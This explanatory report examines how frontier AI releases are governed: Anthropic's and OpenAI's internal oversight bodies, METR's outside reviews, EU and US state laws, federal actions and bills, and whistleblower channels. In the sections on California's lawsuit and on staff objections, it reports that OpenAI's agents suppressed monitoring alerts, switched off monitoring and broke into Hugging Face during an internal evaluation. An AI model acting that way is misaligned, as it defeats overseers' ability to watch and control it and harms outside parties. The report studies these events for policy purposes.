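Anthropic's policy contains even less information about the trust's independence. It does not cover who appoints or removes the trustees, how long they serve, or whether they have staff. The trust's right to approve marginal risk arguments is part of the policy, so the board can remove it after consulting the trust, without the trust's consent. The trust's best protection may be its power to elect directors who would refuse to remove that right.

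A company can also weaken an ethics board by using its payments to the board as leverage, Schuett and colleagues warn. Meta reduced this problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, by paying several years' money in advance into a separate trust. The board's budget was $20 million a year. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding, but the Oversight Board had no say over the release of AI models.

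Companies can also bypass a board by not asking it. In 2022, Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board. Google shut down an external AI council a week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members.

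A board that needs a large majority to act, or has trouble assembling a quorum, may not decide in time. That would weaken its power to halt a release, but not a rule that requires its consent before one.

Defenders of these arrangements can reasonably reply that complete outsiders would be more independent but would know less. Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards see the company's plans early and can raise a concern before the company announces a launch date. They also have a legal duty to put the mission first on safety questions, and must take annual training in it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the restructuring deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

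A powerful committee may also rarely need to use its power in public, because executives who expect it to refuse a model may improve the safeguards or drop the launch before it votes. From outside, this committee would look the same as one that never objects to anything. Christiano wants people to judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. OpenAI could apply this to the committee by publishing each formal request for delay, with the reason and the length of the delay. It could withhold details that would help an attacker.

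### What a share listing could change

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the for-profit company's directors. The company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares with a vote on directors, although the memorandum makes exceptions for some Class B shares. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that right as exclusive.

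The Foundation could give up its Class N shares if its own board agreed. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Even if they do, a delay ordered by the committee, which now would disappoint customers and a limited group of investors, could cause the share price to fall after a listing. The rule that directors may consider only the mission would help them defend such a delay if it counted as a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not published how it defines those terms.

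Anthropic's policy does not cover the company's planned listing. The trust would keep its role in approving marginal risk arguments unless the board changed the policy, but new shareholders would have a stake in who sits on that board. Before buying shares, they would need to know how many directors the trust elects, whether shareholders can change the trust's powers, and what happens if the trust refuses to approve a Risk Report for a model that already earns much of the company's revenue.

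## Outside evaluators: what they see and what they can do

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee get most of their evidence from the companies they oversee. An outside evaluator can give them and the public a second account. But the company usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and binds it to confidentiality, so the evaluator's influence depends heavily on the terms of their agreement.

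An evaluator has the least power when it can only advise the company in private, because managers can ignore the advice without anyone else knowing. If the evaluator may publish its disagreement, it can embarrass the company and alert customers, regulators and the company's own staff. Requiring the company to answer objections in writing would go further, since managers would have to give reasons that others could check later. The strongest power would be a contract that barred the company from releasing a model until the evaluator agreed.

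Outside evaluators can advise and sometimes publish, but at most AI companies an outsider "cannot stop anything", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

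Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in two situations. The first is when the trust asks for it. The second is when the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore doesn't need outside review unless the trust asks for it.

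Williams and Freund criticised these conditions as too narrow when Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, and warned that the company would be "grading its own homework". The trust gained its power to request reviews two months later. It had not used that power for the August Risk Report when thezvi wrote about the report, and he thought the trust should use it next time.

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and anyone above them in their reporting chain from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers also need experience of how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead.

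The rules on commercial dependence are looser. Anthropic wants to avoid reviewers that rely "entirely" on AI developers for their income and standing, so a firm that earned four-fifths of its income from developers could arguably still qualify. The policy also does not specify who pays the reviewer. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its largest assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still depends on AI companies for access, which they can refuse next time.

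A reviewer sees nearly everything in the sections it reviews. Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish a judgement of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer and Anthropic disagree. The reviewer must not disclose confidential information but is otherwise free to publish, even about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

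The review can come too late to affect the decision it examines. The reviewer normally receives the report after Anthropic's two executives have approved it, and then has 30 days to comment. In practice, reviews have taken longer. The August report covered models as of July 15, and METR published its reviews of two sections on October 20 and November 5, 97 and 113 days later. A review this late can still lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model, but by then people will have been using the model for months.

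The policy does not require Anthropic to respond to its reviewers. After the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues responded voluntarily. They largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

The most detailed disagreement on record concerns the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the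 participants believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey's design. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. The survey also included a statement that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the label on its key table described capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

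Five employees did not give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had in effect counted that person as a no. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

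METR also objected to the argument itself, because evidence against full automation was not enough to show that the risk was low. If AI agents ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Those were good reasons in April, but the evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so an evaluator judging the same report before the launch would not have had it.

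METR and Anthropic discussed the review for about seven weeks. METR began work on March 6, sent a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two versions on April 27. The second version left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, but kept the criticisms of the answer options and the wider argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

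### Standing access

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same first step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. An evaluator with standing access can look for evidence that the company's own authors left out, and does not have to wait for a finished report.

Anthropic had started to carry out its promise by mid-October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), their access is close to that of Anthropic's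 own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

It is less clear how far OpenAI has kept its own promise. It had already given METR access for particular projects, including the six-day inquiry after the Hugging Face incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might go rogue inside the companies, and let METR test internal models and read their step-by-step reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could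 disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. An evaluator with standing access could follow a model from training to release, but access through a pilot like this ends with the study.

### What METR could not publish

METR's longest stay at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, began before the September promises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

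METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

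Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

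Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the methods that speed up its research could speed up everyone else's. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

METR's access also exposed a difference between two versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one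 of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

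The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which also helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is many times larger than that difference, so they cannot establish whether the pace has doubled, and Anthropic decides. Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted report that covers the model.

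The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed considerably during 2026. The review published on October 20 was much lighter than the November review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the October announcement.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
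|---|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report, automated research | Internal documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Interviews and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic made the most redactions when METR had the widest access, and none when Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they cannot publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been with its evaluator.

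### Whether evaluators should be able to stop a release

There are good reasons not to give evaluators a veto. An evaluator that approves a release shares responsibility for it, so it may be reluctant to publish evidence against the model later. METR reported that Anthropic's February argument was weak but that its conclusion was probably right. With a veto, METR would have had to turn that mixed judgement into a yes or no. Companies would also have more reason to pick lenient evaluators or share less with strict ones.

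A veto would also be slow if reviews took as long as they do now. METR took seven weeks to review one section of one report. If METR had held up Opus 4.6 until Anthropic produced better evidence, it would have delayed a model whose risk in this area it later judged to be very low.

Publishing an objection, however, works only if somebody responds to it. A company can release the model anyway, and can weaken the objection by redacting the evidence that would persuade others. An evaluator without a veto also has a reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to be invited back.

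Requiring the company to answer objections in writing before the release would avoid many of these problems. In the February case, Anthropic would have had to defend or repair its survey before relying on it, but it would still have made the decision and been responsible for it. The company could still give a poor answer and go ahead, but the board and the trust would have both the objection and the answer while they could still intervene.

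For the most serious risks, a company could add a short contractual hold that gave the evaluator time to obtain missing evidence and then expired. The expiry would limit how long a mistaken objection could delay a release, though a company might simply wait for the hold to end. A contract also binds a company only for as long as it lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks, and that legislation made it binding only later.

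## What the law requires and when governments can stop a release

A law can bind every developer, including those that would never sign a contract with an outside evaluator. How far it affects a release depends on the powers it gives the government. Officials might be able to make a company record who makes its safety decisions and hand over its test results, punish it after something goes wrong, or block the release. California and New York have passed laws that cover disclosure and punishment, and the European Union can also order a model off its market. No federal AI law gives the United States government that power, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline.

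### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers have to test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that sign have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

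A company that signs must assign responsibility for managing severe risks, from the staff who own each risk up to the people who oversee them. It must set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. It must then send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to cover why the risk is acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to go ahead. The written justification that OpenAI promises for each model closely follows these terms.

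The company still chooses its own criteria, and the AI Office does not have to approve anything. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the full case for a release until three weeks afterward.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine up to the same limit.

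The Commission would normally gather documents, evaluate the model and talk to the developer before ordering a withdrawal. Four months is a short time for these steps, so the absence of withdrawal orders by December would be weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to issue one. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A withdrawal order applies only in the EU and cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

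### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener then based SB 53 on the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group that Newsom had convened, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office.

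SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but it does not have to name the person who approves the release.

With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describes any part outside evaluators played. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

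The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company can face a penalty for breaking a definite promise in its own framework. xAI says only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, a promise it can hardly break. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

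Under SB 53, California receives information about releases but cannot stop one. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and others (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. One choice could be how much to ask companies about their use of AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies disclose sporadically how much research and decision-making they have delegated to agents. These disclosures are voluntary, and each company uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues propose a common federal standard, which companies could also follow in the reports that state laws require.

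New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

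Both states therefore considered a rule against dangerous releases and settled for disclosure.

### Voluntary testing

The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024, under an even earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. It gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

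These tests have changed products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, which the companies then strengthened. The testers did not hold back a release in any of these cases.

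The UK institute is one of the most experienced testers in any government, but it has no legal power to demand a model, so it can lose access at another country's request. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

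### How the US government restricted two companies

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of advanced AI. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer shares the model with its first "trusted partners".

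Taking part is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had stopped a release by other means. It issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just introduced, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. On June 26, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

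The government asked OpenAI to restrict its model, whereas it had ordered Anthropic to do so. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic, its main rival, lose two models, so it had good reason to expect an order if it refused. Officials approved GPT-5.6 Sol's customers one at a time, and executives complained of conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions.

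CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that secrecy favours large companies, because they had seen the rules in advance and open-source developers mostly had not.

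*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for a separate accord, which is also nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and they have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could give boards a second source of evidence, but a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

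| Arrangement | Must the company write down how it decides? | Does the government receive results? | Can it punish the company afterwards? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but its approval is not needed beforehand |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in general terms | Summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
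| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, in general terms | Incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Yes | Yes, as in June 2026 |

### The proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals to regulate advanced AI is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

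The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the first version in July, and the Democrat Lori Trahan cosponsored it. They wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state rules in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it. Her version relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials trying to block a model might find it harder to explain what the developer had failed to do.

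Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill also relies on independent testers, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model and could not release it while officials were still deciding.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had released an outline through Jacobs's office on November 19. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The federal testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated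 AI research.

They consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

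### California's suit against OpenAI

A government that cannot block a release may still be able to sue over the harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, and he argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

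The case will probably depend largely on what OpenAI should have expected. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

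OpenAI's response could help either side. If every major developer knew that agents could misbehave this way, the attack was easier to foresee. But if none of them knew how to prevent it, a judge may find it harder to decide what a careful company would have done. The suit could also discourage companies from publishing information about their failures if a prosecutor can quote it in court.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Those profits could far exceed SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. The order could also affect future models, for instance by setting conditions for testing them. The case is at an early stage, and no court has decided whether developing an AI model without adequate safeguards can be a public nuisance.

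### Whether a government should have a veto

The main argument for a public veto is that a company bears only part of the loss if a release goes wrong. In the earlier example, where the benefit was 1, the company bore 9 of a total loss of 99, so it accepted a risk of up to 10% instead of 1%.

Lawsuits can narrow this gap. Suppose there is a probability q that a court makes the company pay for the other 90. At a 4% risk of harm, the release is then worth

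0.96 − 0.04 × (9 + 90q) = 0.6 − 3.6q

to the company, which is negative if q is above 1/6. A one-in-six chance of having to pay for all the damage would be enough to make the company hold the model back.

But bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose. If that limit is 20, the release is worth at least 0.96 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16, and the company goes ahead even if it is certain to lose in court. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms. The disasters that capability thresholds describe may cause more damage than any developer could pay for, and a court cannot compensate people who have died. Governments have the strongest reason to step in before a release in these cases.

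Officials have skewed incentives too. The public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits they missed because of a delay. Suppose an official counts the full loss of 99 from a disaster but only a tenth of the benefit of 1 from a safe release. The highest risk of disaster the official would accept is 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%. Releasing a model with a 0.5% risk would benefit society on average (0.995 − 0.495 = +0.5), but this official would refuse it. In June, OpenAI argued that keeping its model from businesses and network defenders left critical infrastructure more exposed to attack.

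A government also needs people who can judge the evidence, and many of the best evaluators work for the companies or for a few small nonprofits. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

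The most serious objection may be that an administration that approves customers one at a time could reward its friends or punish companies that criticise it. After Anthropic warned about its own model's cyber abilities, some of Trump's allies blamed the company and its chief executive for the need for closer scrutiny. If disclosing risks leads to restrictions, other companies will be tempted to keep quiet. But the administration also restricted OpenAI that month, so simple hostility is a less convincing explanation for the order against Anthropic. Outsiders cannot determine whether the order was politically motivated while the threshold remains classified.

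A veto would be harder to abuse if the government had to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and allow appeals in court. Some of the criteria would have to stay secret, since a detailed test of cyberattack skills could help attackers. But the June restrictions show that the government can already stop a release without any of these protections, so rejecting a formal veto would not remove the danger of political misuse.

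A veto over public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal evaluation. Of the three proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act calls for government evaluators to test models before companies use them internally. Even that testing might have come too late, because the breach happened during OpenAI's own testing.

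## Staff who object, and lessons from spaceflight and aviation

During a company's own testing, its employees are usually the first who could notice a danger. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The employees said that no extra controls followed, according to 杨's summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its development work.

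In this case the warning reached people with the power to act, but they carried on. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe has several ways to object, but few of them require anyone to respond.

| Option | Who receives the objection | Does anyone have to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object in review | At Anthropic, the report's authors, then the approvers, the board and the trust; at OpenAI, the launch team or the Safety Advisory Group | No |
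| Report a breach of policy | At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; at OpenAI, a manager, the Compliance or Legal team, or an anonymous line | Yes, both companies promise to look into it |
| Go to the board | At Anthropic, a director, if the complaint concerns the officer; at OpenAI, the safety committee, if Compliance passes the concern on | Anthropic must investigate a reported breach; OpenAI's committee has no stated duty to reply |
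| Go to a regulator | In California, the attorney general; in the EU, a national authority | Not in California; EU authorities normally owe feedback within three months |
| Speak publicly | The press and the public | No |

### Reporting a concern inside the company

Anthropic's formal channel covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, without going through the officer who runs the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board's quarterly updates cover these reports.

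Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report concerns, and not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling legally protected reports to regulators.

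However, employees can use this channel only to allege that Anthropic broke its policy, and the policy leaves most release decisions to the judgement of two executives. If they read the Risk Report, judge the risk acceptable and sign, they have followed the policy even if their judgement is poor. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, made a similar point about scope in the title of *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

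OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers a wider range of concerns. Staff can report any good-faith worry that a model might harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company.

But OpenAI handles these concerns less formally than misconduct. An employee who reports a colleague for fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, interviews, a finding and normally an update within 30 days. When an employee reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, the Compliance team checks with specialists whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may then close the matter or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process "is not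 considered a formal investigation". An intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct and goes through the full procedure.

The case for the lighter process is reasonable, since Compliance staff aren't qualified to overrule biologists on a biological risk, and OpenAI points out that people can disagree about safety in good faith. But the process would have done little for the two employees who wrote to executives about monitoring. The decision-makers already had the employees' warning, so Compliance could have concluded that the right people had considered it.

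### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable colleague, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee shows that such a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

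Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. These intervals are long compared with a launch schedule. If an employee reports a danger the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors may not hear of it for three months.

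LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* particularly welcomes a change that lets any employee, not only a covered one, tell the authorities that a company has made misleading statements about its safety framework or failed to follow it. An employee who knows that a published test result is false can therefore report it.

LawAI is more critical of the rest. A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and an employee will rarely be able to estimate that. The law does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", though an employee who sues may also win damages. If the company has not broken the law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to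 act on a report. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, the attorney general's office is hiring an AI expert, who should at least help it understand the reports it receives.

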